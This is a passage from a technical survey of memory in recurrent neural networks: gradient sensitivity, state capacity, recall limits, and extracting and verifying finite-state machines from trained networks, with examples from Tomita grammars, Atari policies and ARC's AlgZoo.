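The same $\lambda$ applies at every step, so the effects of a small change add up. Lowering $\lambda$ from 0.999 to 0.998 cuts what remains after 1,000 steps from 37% to 14%. If the inputs are independent of one another, with mean 0 and variance 1, the sensitivity of the state to $\lambda$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{dh_t}{d\lambda}\right)^2\right] = \frac{1+\lambda^2}{(1-\lambda^2)^3}$$

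Zucchet and Orvieto recommend two corrections. The network should multiply its inputs by $\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}$, which stops the state from growing as $\lambda$ approaches 1. It should also learn a number $\nu$ in place of $\lambda$, with $\lambda = \exp(-\exp(\nu))$, so that equal steps in $\nu$ become ever finer steps in $\lambda$. The table gives typical (root-mean-square) values:

| $\lambda$ | Steps until half is forgotten | Size of the state | Sensitivity to $\lambda$ | Sensitivity to $\nu$, with both corrections |
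|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2.3 | 16 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 7.1 | 500 | 0.70 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 22 | 16,000 | 0.71 |

Making the memory ten times as long makes the unit about 32 times as sensitive without the corrections, but hardly changes the sensitivity with them. The corrections work less well when successive inputs resemble one another. According to Zucchet and Orvieto, LSTMs and many linear recurrent layers already contain something like both corrections, which may be one reason they are easier to train than fully connected networks. In a fully connected network, each weight typically affects every eigenvalue, so the sensitivity spreads to all the weights.

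In a toy model in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, the largest learning rate that still works falls with the fourth to fifth power of the delay, at least when the network uses slow points. Doubling the delay therefore reduces that rate by a factor of 16 to 32. *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) examines how long a dependency can be and still be learned from a given number of training sequences. This maximum length depends on how fast the training signal fades with distance. Suppose, for illustration, that noise in the gradient falls with the square root of the number of sequences. If the signal shrinks by 10% per step, ten times as much data extends the maximum length by only 11 steps. If the signal is proportional to 1 divided by the distance, the same increase in data roughly triples it.

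*Learning infinite context windows in recurrent architectures via spatial neural computing* (2026) instead presents a network whose eigenvalues stay on the unit circle, where gradients neither vanish nor explode. Zucchet and Orvieto's analysis suggests this may not be enough, because weights can remain hard to learn even when an orthogonal matrix has solved the gradient problem.

### Networks that see only a recent window

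A network may also forget because its update is a contraction, which brings any two hidden states closer together at every step, whatever the input. The influence of each symbol then fades steadily. In *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines*, Hammer and Tiňo (2003) proved that small weights make the update a contraction in networks with squashing functions. A definite memory machine, whose output depends only on the last few symbols, can approximate such a network arbitrarily closely on inputs of any length. Maass and Sontag showed that Gaussian noise limits a network to definite languages, the counterpart of these machines.

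A network that works as a general finite-state machine also contracts its hidden states, but only locally, around each state of the machine. Two binary strings that differ only in their first symbol have different parity, so a network that computes parity must keep their hidden states apart however long the strings are. Training usually starts from small weights, which limit the network to a window of recent inputs, so the weights have to grow before the network can learn parity.

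Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková found that even before training, the hidden states of recurrent networks with small weights form clusters that correspond to the most recent input symbols. Finding clusters in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that training created them.

Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, worked out how long the window is. Suppose each step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most $\lambda$, and let $C$ be a bound on the direct effect of one input on the state. Then a copy of the network that sees only the last $k$ inputs stays within $\varepsilon$ of the full network if

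$$k \ge \log_{1/\lambda}\left(\frac{C}{(1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon}\right)$$

With $C = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the window is 66 steps for $\lambda = 0.9$ and 917 steps for $\lambda = 0.99$.

They then forced networks to be contractions during training and compared them with unrestricted ones. Simple recurrent networks did about equally well with or without the constraint on four tasks, including predicting words and predicting notes in Bach chorales. LSTMs did little or no worse with the constraint on the chorales and on labelling travel queries, but it raised their perplexity on Wikipedia text from 95.7 to 113.2.

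Miller and Hardt attribute much of the gap between the restricted and unrestricted LSTMs not to a need for long memory but to their method of enforcing contraction, which restricts an LSTM more than necessary. On real text, they found that the unrestricted LSTMs contracted too, over about 80 steps for a model that predicts characters and about 100 for one that predicts words. They conjecture that a network with a fixed window can always approximate a recurrent network trained in practice.

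The conjecture is plausible for the language models of that time. A contraction over 100 words only means that differences have started to shrink by then, so some influence can last longer. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018), Khandelwal and colleagues found that an LSTM language model used about 200 words of context on average. Word order made no difference beyond the last 50 words, so the model apparently retained little more than the topic from earlier text. As a general claim, however, the conjecture conflicts with the parity networks, which no fixed window can approximate.

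### How much a hidden state can hold

A network that has to copy $n$ symbols needs a different hidden state for every possible string, as explained earlier. With an alphabet of size $s$ there are $s^n$ strings, but a state of $B$ bits has at most $2^B$ values. For random strings, therefore,

$$P(\text{correct copy}) \le \frac{2^B}{s^n}$$

A perfect score therefore requires at least $n \log_2 s$ bits. A network that is ten bits short will copy fewer than one string in a thousand. This limit holds for any update rule or training method.

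One recurrent layer of Olmo Hybrid, for example, stores about 8.8 million bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries 16.6 bits, so the layer can hold at most about 530,000 random tokens, and only if it uses every bit of every number. But each of the layer's 30 matrices has room for only 96 perpendicular keys. If every matrix stored different items, the layer could hold 2,880 items without interference, about 185 times fewer than the 530,000-token limit.

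An attention layer's record has no such limit. In the Olmo Hybrid paper by Merrill and colleagues, a standard attention layer stores 268 million numbers at 32,000 tokens, 485 times as many as the recurrent layer. The recurrent state is about as large as attention's record of 68 tokens.

The same bound applies to associative recall. If the query could contain any of the keys, the network has to store the value for every key.

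### Copying and recall in practice

Jelassi and colleagues, in *Repeat After Me* (2024), proved a version of this bound and tested copying in transformers and in recurrent layers such as Mamba. The transformers needed fewer examples to learn to copy and generalised better to longer strings. The researchers also gave pretrained language models a phone book and asked for one person's number. When the phone book was long enough, a transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion.

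More recent recurrent layers still have this weakness. Merrill and colleagues trained small networks to look up one entry in a list of random bits. A network made only of Gated DeltaNet layers was right 83% of the time with 64 bits and 68% of the time with 128. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A hybrid network that also had attention made no mistakes.

They see this as the expected result of a bounded state, but the bound can't be the cause, because a single 16 × 16 matrix of 16-bit numbers can hold about 4,000 bits, far more than 128. The two scores fit a network that recalls about 43 to 45 entries correctly and guesses the rest. A limit on the number of entries, well below the number of bits available, would be consistent with interference between keys, though the network may also have learned a poor way of storing the list.

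In large models, attention makes up for much of the weakness. The table shows how Olmo Hybrid and the transformer Olmo 3 score on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts.

| Model | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, with stretched position codes | 95.8 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, with stretched position codes | 92.8 | 90.0 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, without position codes | 92.2 | 88.4 | 85.0 |

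The hybrid does slightly worse than Olmo 3 on short texts and clearly better on long ones. Both models use full attention in a quarter of their layers, and the hybrid's recurrent layers replace layers in Olmo 3 that attend to only the last 4,096 tokens. The result therefore doesn't show that recurrent layers recall better than full attention. At 64,000 tokens, removing the position codes also helped the hybrid more than replacing those layers did.

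### Carrying grammatical number through a sentence

Subject–verb agreement requires very little capacity, and researchers have traced it to individual units in one LSTM. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), Lakretz and colleagues studied a 1,300-unit network trained only to predict the next word. They switched off one unit at a time and tested whether the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one.

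Two units are largely responsible for subject-verb agreement over longer distances, one for singular subjects and one for plural ones. Their input gates open at the subject and then close, while their forget gates stay near 1 until the verb. Each unit works as a one-bit memory of the kind described above. Many other units encode grammatical number, but only over short distances, so agreement with a nearby subject still worked when the researchers switched off either of the two long-distance units. Other units that track the structure of the sentence partly control when the number units update.

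A mechanism with so little capacity should fail when a sentence contains two long dependencies at once. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are missing", the network has to remember that "keys" is plural while it carries the singular "man" past "cabinets". Lakretz and colleagues tested nested sentences of this type in *Mechanisms for handling nested dependencies in neural-network language models and humans* (2021). The LSTM did worse than chance on the inner verb, while people stayed above chance. These dependencies span only a few words, well within the window that Miller and Hardt measured, so the failure comes from holding two items at once.

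Poor recall seems to be the more serious weakness for predicting ordinary text. Merrill and colleagues cite work by Arora and colleagues, who attribute most of the gap between linear recurrent networks and transformers to the recurrent networks' difficulty recalling information from earlier in the text.

### The failure that each mechanism predicts

Longer distances should affect the mechanisms described so far in different ways. Merged states should not fail, because the network restores a clean state at every step. A counter loses accuracy with each update. Slots and key-value matrices are limited mainly by the number of items that arrive in the meantime, so a long stretch of irrelevant input should do little harm if the gates keep it out.

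| Mechanism | Predicted failure | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Merged states | None, once the network has learned them | Yes. Van Rossem and Saxe's parity networks worked at 1,000 times the training length. |
| Counter | Drift | Yes. Weiss and colleagues and Lan and colleagues both observed it. |
| Slots | Items in the wrong order at new lengths | Yes, by Wang and colleagues, for slots that change over time. |
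| Slots | Overflow when there are more items than slots | Only indirectly, through the LSTM's errors on nested agreement. |
| Key-value matrix | Interference between keys | Partly. Merrill and colleagues found that recall gets worse with more entries, but did not show that overlapping keys are the cause. |

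## Can a finite-state machine be extracted from a trained network and trusted?

Researchers can often extract a small, accurate finite-state machine from a network that has learned a regular language. Proving that the machine agrees with the network on every input is much harder, and for some classes of network no general procedure can do it. An extracted machine is more dependable for finding the network's mistakes, because anyone can confirm a suspected mistake by running the network on the input in question.

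### Three ways to extract a machine

Take the language that contains the empty string, ab, abab, ababab and so on. Its smallest complete machine has three states: Start, which accepts; Half, for strings that still need a b; and Dead, for strings that no continuation can repair. Suppose a network with two hidden units has learned this language and behaves as follows:

| String read | Hidden state | Does the network accept? |
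|---|---|---|
| (empty) | (0.95, 0.90) | Yes |
| a | (0.92, −0.94) | No |
| ab | (0.96, 0.93) | Yes |
| aba | (0.90, −0.95) | No |
| b | (−0.93, −0.91) | No |
| aa | (−0.95, −0.96) | No |

The oldest method is to cluster the hidden states. Here the empty string clearly clusters with ab, a with aba, and b with aa. The next step is to find the transitions by checking where each symbol leads from the members of each cluster. Reading an a after the empty string or ab leads to the cluster of a and aba, so the machine moves from Start to Half on a. If the same symbol leads from members of one cluster to different clusters, most versions choose the most common destination, while *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* splits the original cluster.

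The user usually has to choose the number of clusters. With only two, Start and Half might be grouped together. Reading a *b* would then sometimes lead back to the same cluster and sometimes to Dead, so the machine would look random although the network is not. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) therefore recommends choosing too many clusters rather than too few. A standard minimisation algorithm can merge the redundant ones afterwards.

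*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) used another method, Dana Angluin's L* algorithm from 1987, with a trained network as the teacher. L* learns a finite-state machine by asking the teacher two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether a particular string is in the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed machine is correct, and if it isn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample.

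In the example, L* starts by asking about the empty string, a, b, aa and ab. The network rejects a, b and aa, so L* treats them as one state and proposes a machine with two states. Because a followed by b is a valid string, this machine also accepts b followed by b. The network rejects bb, which is therefore a counterexample. L* now checks what happens to each string when it adds a b:

| String | Accepted? | Accepted with a b added? | State |
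|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Yes | No | Start |
| a | No | Yes | Half |
| b | No | No | Dead |
| aa | No | No | Dead |
| ab | Yes | No | Start |

The extra column separates a from b, and L* proposes the correct machine.

Running the network is enough to answer a membership query, but not an equivalence query. Weiss and colleagues handle equivalence queries by building a second, rougher machine from the network's hidden states. That machine starts with all the hidden states in one region. If the two machines disagree on a string, running the network on it shows which is wrong. If L*'s machine is wrong, L* receives the string as a counterexample; otherwise, the method splits a region of the rougher machine. The process stops when the machines agree or time runs out, though both machines can be wrong even when they agree.

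Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, start from a tree in which every prefix of the sample strings has its own state. They merge two states if the network gives both the same answer and their hidden states point in nearly the same direction:

$$\cos(h_1, h_2) > 1 - \kappa$$

In the example, the empty string and ab have a cosine similarity of 0.9999. Merging them creates a loop, so the machine can accept abababab even though the tree contained nothing longer than aba. The empty string and a have a similarity of about 0.02 and remain separate.

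The threshold matters. On this same language, Merrill and Tsilivis found that $\kappa = 0.5$ merged so many states that the machine accepted only the empty string. With $\kappa = 0.01$, the machine was correct but had redundant states, which minimisation removed. They also prove that merging is safe for a nearly saturated tanh network with $d$ units if

$$\sqrt{\kappa} < \sqrt{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} - \epsilon\right)$$

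where $\epsilon$ is the largest distance between a hidden state and its saturated version, after scaling both to length 1. For 100 units and $\kappa = 0.01$, $\epsilon$ has to be below about 0.029. The states that merge are then the same state of the saturated network, which may still behave differently from the trained one.

### Accuracy, size and the errors that extraction finds

The usual benchmark is the Tomita grammars, seven small regular languages over two symbols. The example above is one of them, and another requires an even number of each symbol.

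| Method | Type of network | Results on the seven languages |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering (Wang and colleagues) | Multiplies state units by input units | Correct in 75% of attempts on average, from 50% to 100% depending on the language |
| Queries (Weiss and colleagues) | GRU | Correct for all seven, in under two seconds each |
| State merging (Merrill and Tsilivis) | Elman network | Always correct for six; correct in three of five runs for the seventh |

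Wang and colleagues' average includes attempts with as few as three clusters, which explains many of the failures. On the language that was difficult for state merging, the machines it extracted were still 99.6% accurate, while a clustering method applied to the same network reached 57%.

Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on larger, randomly generated languages and recovered the exact training language from 36 of them. One set of nine GRUs was trained on languages whose smallest correct machines had 10 states. Eight of the machines extracted from these GRUs had 10 or 11 states and one had 155, and on average the nine agreed with their networks on 99.9% of strings of 1,000 symbols. An older method, which divides the range of every hidden unit in half, often produced over 60,000 states for the same networks without finishing. But in one LSTM experiment, the query method stopped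 at a two-state machine that fitted the network poorly.

The counterexamples also exposed mistakes that ordinary tests had missed. An LSTM trained to recognise simple e-mail addresses made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted "25.net", "2hs.net" and "5x.nem", none of which has an @ sign. However, the method failed to extract an accurate machine. After nearly three minutes, L* proposed one with 134 states that did little better than guessing on the training strings, and the next round ran out of time.

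With nested brackets, each counterexample typically let L* add one more level of nesting to the machine. The machine extracted from a GRU eventually handled eight levels, and the search found an unbalanced string that the GRU wrongly accepted. When Weiss and colleagues looked for counterexamples by random sampling instead, the machine reached only two levels in the same time.

A correct machine can also be a poor description of its network. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a network classified every test string of up to 15 symbols correctly but only about 1% of strings of 200 symbols. The machine they extracted from it classified all of the long strings correctly, because it matched the language the network was supposed to learn. An auditor who relied on the machine would have missed the network's failures.

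Extraction gets easier if training continues after the network has stopped making mistakes. Merrill and Tsilivis compared an Elman network after 2 and 20 rounds of training. Its test accuracy was 100% both times, but after 20 rounds they needed far fewer strings to extract the correct machine. For most of the languages, the number of states before minimisation also tended to fall, which fits the state merging that van Rossem and Saxe observed during training.

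### Is the machine in the network or in the analysis?

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1994) that extraction can return a finite-state machine even when the network doesn't work like one. Two hidden states count as the same machine state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Clustering instead groups hidden states that are close together, but in some systems small differences grow, so states in the same cluster can later lead to different outputs.

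In one of Kolen's examples, a number $x$ between 0 and 1 doubles at every step, with any whole part dropped. The output is A if $x$ is in the lowest third of the range, B in the middle third and C in the highest.

| Step | 0 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from 0.3 | 0.3 (A) | 0.8 (C) | 0.2 (A) | 0.4 (B) | 0.8 (C) |
| Starting from 0.301 | 0.301 (A) | 0.816 (C) | 0.264 (A) | 0.528 (B) | 0.056 (A) |

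Clusters half as wide would delay the split by only one step. Kolen also ran a network of three tanh units from a thousand starting states, all within 0.01 of a central point. After seven updates, the runs no longer all gave the same output.

Kolen also objects that the observer's choice of regions can determine what kind of machine a system appears to be. For example, an observer might record at regular intervals whether a dot on a spinning wheel is on the right or the left. Each turn gives a run of r's and then a run of l's, with lengths that differ by at most one. Together, the sequences from wheels of all speeds form a language that needs a counter or a stack. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the same wheels produce a language with three nearly equal runs, which no stack machine can recognise. The example is a little artificial, though, because a single wheel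 at a fixed speed produces only a few different sequences.

Whether the objections apply to a particular network depends on how it updates its state. Dividing the network's states into regions gives an exact machine if all states in a region have the same output and each input symbol sends the whole region into a single region. By induction, the machine is correct for strings of every length. Anselmi's ranges for "carry" and "no carry" meet this condition. No finite division can meet this condition for the doubling number, because it can produce infinitely many different output sequences.

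Two findings suggest that networks that have learned a regular language well will have such regions. According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Mike Casey proved in 1996 that a network that robustly models a regular language must organise its states to correspond to the target machine. Manolios and Fanelli (1994) observed in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* that, with enough training, networks can become true finite-state machines because their hidden states settle into attractors.

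Wang and colleagues trained a new network from each of ten random initial hidden states and found that extraction worked about equally well for all of them, given enough clusters. They present this as a further reply to Kolen. The result shows that training can cope with different starting points, but it provides little evidence about whether small differences grow in a network that has already been trained.

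### When no procedure can check the match

Even with a good candidate machine, checking it against the network may be impossible. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied networks that assign a weight to every string, as language models do, and compared them with probabilistic finite-state machines. Their results depend on the type of network:

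| Network | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of ReLU units with rational weights and exact arithmetic; the weights of strings need not add up to 1 | Does a given machine assign the same weight to every string? | Undecidable |
| The same | Does it do so for all strings of up to $m$ symbols? | EXP-hard |
| Any computable activation function; the weights are probabilities that add up to 1 over all finite strings | Does the probability of any string differ by more than $c$? | Decidable |
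| The same, including LSTMs, GRUs and fixed-precision networks | Does it for any string of up to $N$ symbols? | NP-hard |

"Undecidable" means that no procedure gives the right answer in every case. The proof builds on Siegelmann and Sontag's simulation of a Turing machine. The strings contain only the symbol a, and the network updates once for each a it reads. It assigns a string of $n$ a's the weight $1/2^{n+1}$ unless the Turing machine halts, which changes the weights. A one-state machine always assigns $1/2^{n+1}$, so its weights match the network's on every string only if the Turing machine never halts. A procedure that could always decide whether the weights match would therefore solve the halting problem.

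EXP-hard problems are at least as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. In this proof, much of the difficulty comes from writing the limit $m$ in binary, because ten extra digits allow strings about a thousand times longer. For a limit of 1,000, there are only 1,001 strings of a's to check.

In the decidable case, a simple procedure checks the strings one by one. It stops when it finds a string whose probabilities under the two models differ by more than $c$, or when the strings checked so far account for at least $1 - c$ of each model's probability. In the latter case, no remaining string has enough probability to differ by more than $c$. The procedure may still take too long to be practical.

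The NP-hardness proof uses a network with no memory. The probabilistic machine encodes a logic puzzle, and its probabilities differ enough from the network's only if the puzzle has a solution. Comparing the two can therefore be hard even when the network is very simple.

The undecidability result does not apply to networks on actual computers, because they have finitely many states, but ten 32-bit units have $2^{320}$ possible states, which is far too many to check. Marzouk and de la Higuera leave open whether the problem is undecidable for sigmoid and tanh networks.

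### What partial checks can guarantee

A bounded check compares the network and the machine on every string up to some length. With two symbols, there are about 2.1 million strings of up to 20 symbols, which a computer can test quickly. If the network has at most $m$ distinguishable states and the machine has $n$, agreement on all strings shorter than $m + n$ symbols proves that they agree on all strings. However, it is hard to find a value of $m$ small enough to make this check feasible, and $2^{320}$ is far too large.

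Random tests give a probabilistic guarantee. If the network and the machine disagree on a share $\varepsilon$ of strings, the chance that $N$ random strings reveal no disagreement is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N$$

If a network and the machine extracted from it disagree on one string in a thousand, testing about 4,600 random strings gives a 99% chance of finding a disagreement. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav later used sampling to give a probabilistic guarantee for machines extracted from language models, according to Marzouk and de la Higuera.

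Such guarantees hold only for strings drawn in the same way as the test strings. Random strings of brackets and letters rarely contain deep, balanced nesting, which is why random sampling missed the GRU's behaviour beyond two levels. A guarantee based on such strings could be valid even if the extracted machine differs from the network on the deeply nested strings that matter here.

### Forcing a game-playing network to use finitely many states

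A more direct test is to make the network itself run on a finite set of states. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, did this with networks that play Atari games by choosing each action from the screen image and a hidden state. They trained a small network to compress each hidden state into units with values of −1, 0 or 1 and reconstruct it. They inserted this compressor into the recurrent loop and a similar one into the path from the image. Information lost in compression can no longer affect later actions, so if the score is unchanged, the network can play without that information.

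The method was first tested on artificial tasks with known solutions, where it recovered the smallest machine in 11 of 12 configurations. It was then tested on six Atari games, with four compressor sizes for each. Some networks needed more training after the compressor was inserted.

| Game | Original score | Finite-state score | States after minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3–4 |
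| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 6–12 |

The method preserved all or nearly all of the score in four games but not in two others. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board. This situation is rare and the compressor reconstructed it badly, so the finite-state version waited until time ran out. A finite-state machine can therefore match a network almost all the time and still get a decision wrong that half the score depends on.

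The smallest machines seemed easy to interpret. In Pong, the next state depended only on the current image, so the machine needed no memory. In Bowling and Freeway, the machine followed a fixed sequence of actions regardless of the image.

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found that minimising a machine can hide how the original works, because it merges states that play different roles in the game. They therefore kept the full machines, with hundreds or thousands of states, and looked for decision points, where the next state depends on the image. In one Pong machine, an important decision depended on a tiny difference in the ball's position between odd and even rounds.

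They then removed branches one at a time and checked whether the score fell. In all seven Atari games they studied, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score, which left a fixed sequence of actions. For Pong, this nearly reverses the earlier interpretation, in which the machine used only the image. Both strategies can work because these versions of the games are deterministic, so the time and the image usually determine each other. A machine can therefore match the network's play without establishing which strategy the network relies on.

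The approach was less successful in games with chance events. For two simple control tasks, one of them balancing a pole on a cart, Danesh and colleagues obtained machines with two decision points and a clear strategy. For a lunar landing task, pruning left 184 or 230 decision points, depending on the size of the compressor. In randomised Atari games, different episodes mostly passed through different states, and the method produced no readable machine. The networks may have stored many separate action sequences, or the compression may have divided their states badly.

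### From transition tables to programs

A long transition table may follow a simple rule, as in the earlier example of three slots with 1,000 possible states. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that tries to recover such rules automatically. MIPS represents a recurrent network's hidden states as integers, which turns the network into a finite-state machine. It then searches for logical or arithmetic formulas that reproduce the transitions and writes them as Python code.

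MIPS solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. GPT-4, a 2023 language model that has since been far surpassed, solved 30 when asked to write the programs. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 did not, GPT-4 solved 11 that MIPS did not, and both failed on 19. A recurrent network can learn all 62 tasks, so MIPS's 30 failures were failures to turn a network's solution into code.

### A network with 432 parameters

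Some networks are hard to explain even though they are tiny. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes three recurrent ReLU networks in detail. Each reads a sequence of numbers and outputs the position of the second largest.

| Parameters | Hidden units | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Explained? |
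|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | over 99.99% | Yes |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | Only in part |

ARC requires an explanation to yield an estimate of the network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights, without running the network on examples. ARC also measures the "surprise" in an explanation in bits. Checking that a weight is positive, for example, adds one bit. An explanation is complete if its total surprise, including any accuracy it leaves unexplained, is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network. For the smallest network, the total is about 40 bits, which ARC considers plausible for the amount of optimisation involved.

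In the network with 432 parameters, ARC identified what five of the 16 units do. Two of them together keep track of the largest number so far:

$$u_{t+1} = \max(0,\; u_t + v_t), \qquad v_{t+1} = \max(0,\; x_t - u_t - v_t)$$

If the numbers 3, 5 and 4 arrive in turn, $(u, v)$ goes from (0, 0) to (0, 3), then (3, 2), then (5, 0). The sum $u + v$ is always the largest number so far, or 0 if all have been negative. The other three identified units compare the latest number with similar maximums, two of which leave out one earlier number.

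Most of the remaining 11 units have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to a known role. Its formulas for the five units are approximate, with larger errors for more complex units. For the smallest network, ARC could check every region in which the output is a linear function of the inputs, but the number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length. ARC has challenged other researchers to find a method that estimates the 432-parameter network's accuracy as well as random testing does with the same amount of computation.

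None of the extraction methods described above suits this network well, because its inputs are real numbers. L*, for instance, has to try every symbol in every state. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extracts machines that can handle an infinite alphabet. But the running maximum is also a real number, so a machine with a finite set of states could only approximate it.

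### Language models made of logic gates

One informal proposal is to design recurrent language models that are easier to analyse, with weights limited to −1, 0 and 1 and hidden states limited to binary values. Software could then remove the zero weights, replace the arithmetic with logic gates and simplify the resulting circuit. The model would be a finite-state machine, with a circuit in place of a transition table. A SAT solver, which searches for inputs that make a logical formula true, could then look for a hidden state and a word that together produce a forbidden output.

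Critics doubt that the circuit would be easier to understand. A model with such coarse weights would probably need many more of them, perhaps thousands of times as many, and each gate might still contribute to several unrelated features. Gradient descent also can't train discrete weights directly, and rounding them after training tends to reduce accuracy. Koul and colleagues had a similar problem on a much smaller scale. They could not train good finite-state Atari players from scratch and had to convert ordinary networks instead.

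Supporters reply that most weights would be zero and that the simplified circuit might split into separate modules. They have little evidence for this so far, and they concede that SAT solvers may struggle with circuits with millions of connections. A solver could also return a hidden state that the model never reaches in use, so it would have to search over sequences of words as well.

### What an auditor could verify

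If a network is a finite-state machine of manageable size and the auditor has the exact machine, the auditor can answer many questions about the network definitively. Suppose the machine for e-mail addresses has 100 states, and the rule is that every accepted string must contain an @ sign. The auditor only has to track the machine's state and whether an @ has appeared, which gives 200 combinations. Searching these either finds the shortest accepted string without an @ or proves that no such string of any length exists.

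When the extracted machine only approximates the network, a search for rule violations is conclusive only if it finds one. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, extract a machine by querying the network and use the property they want to check to guide the extraction. They report that this finds short counterexamples quickly. The machine can also use one counterexample to suggest others. If the path to "25.net" contains a loop on the digit 2, then "225.net" and "2225.net" may be errors too, and the auditor can try them on the network. If the search finds nothing, the network may still break the rule where it differs from the machine.

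Much of this is lost if the network's memory can grow. A network that counts brackets perfectly would never match a finite-state machine, and each counterexample would only add another level of nesting to the extracted machine. Merrill and Tsilivis suggest that extracting a counter machine may make more sense for LSTMs. If the machine has one counter, an auditor could still determine whether any input leads to a forbidden state. No procedure can do this in every case for machines with two counters that they can test for zero, because such machines can simulate a Turing machine. The auditor would then have to limit the length of the inputs the network may receive and check its behaviour within that limit.
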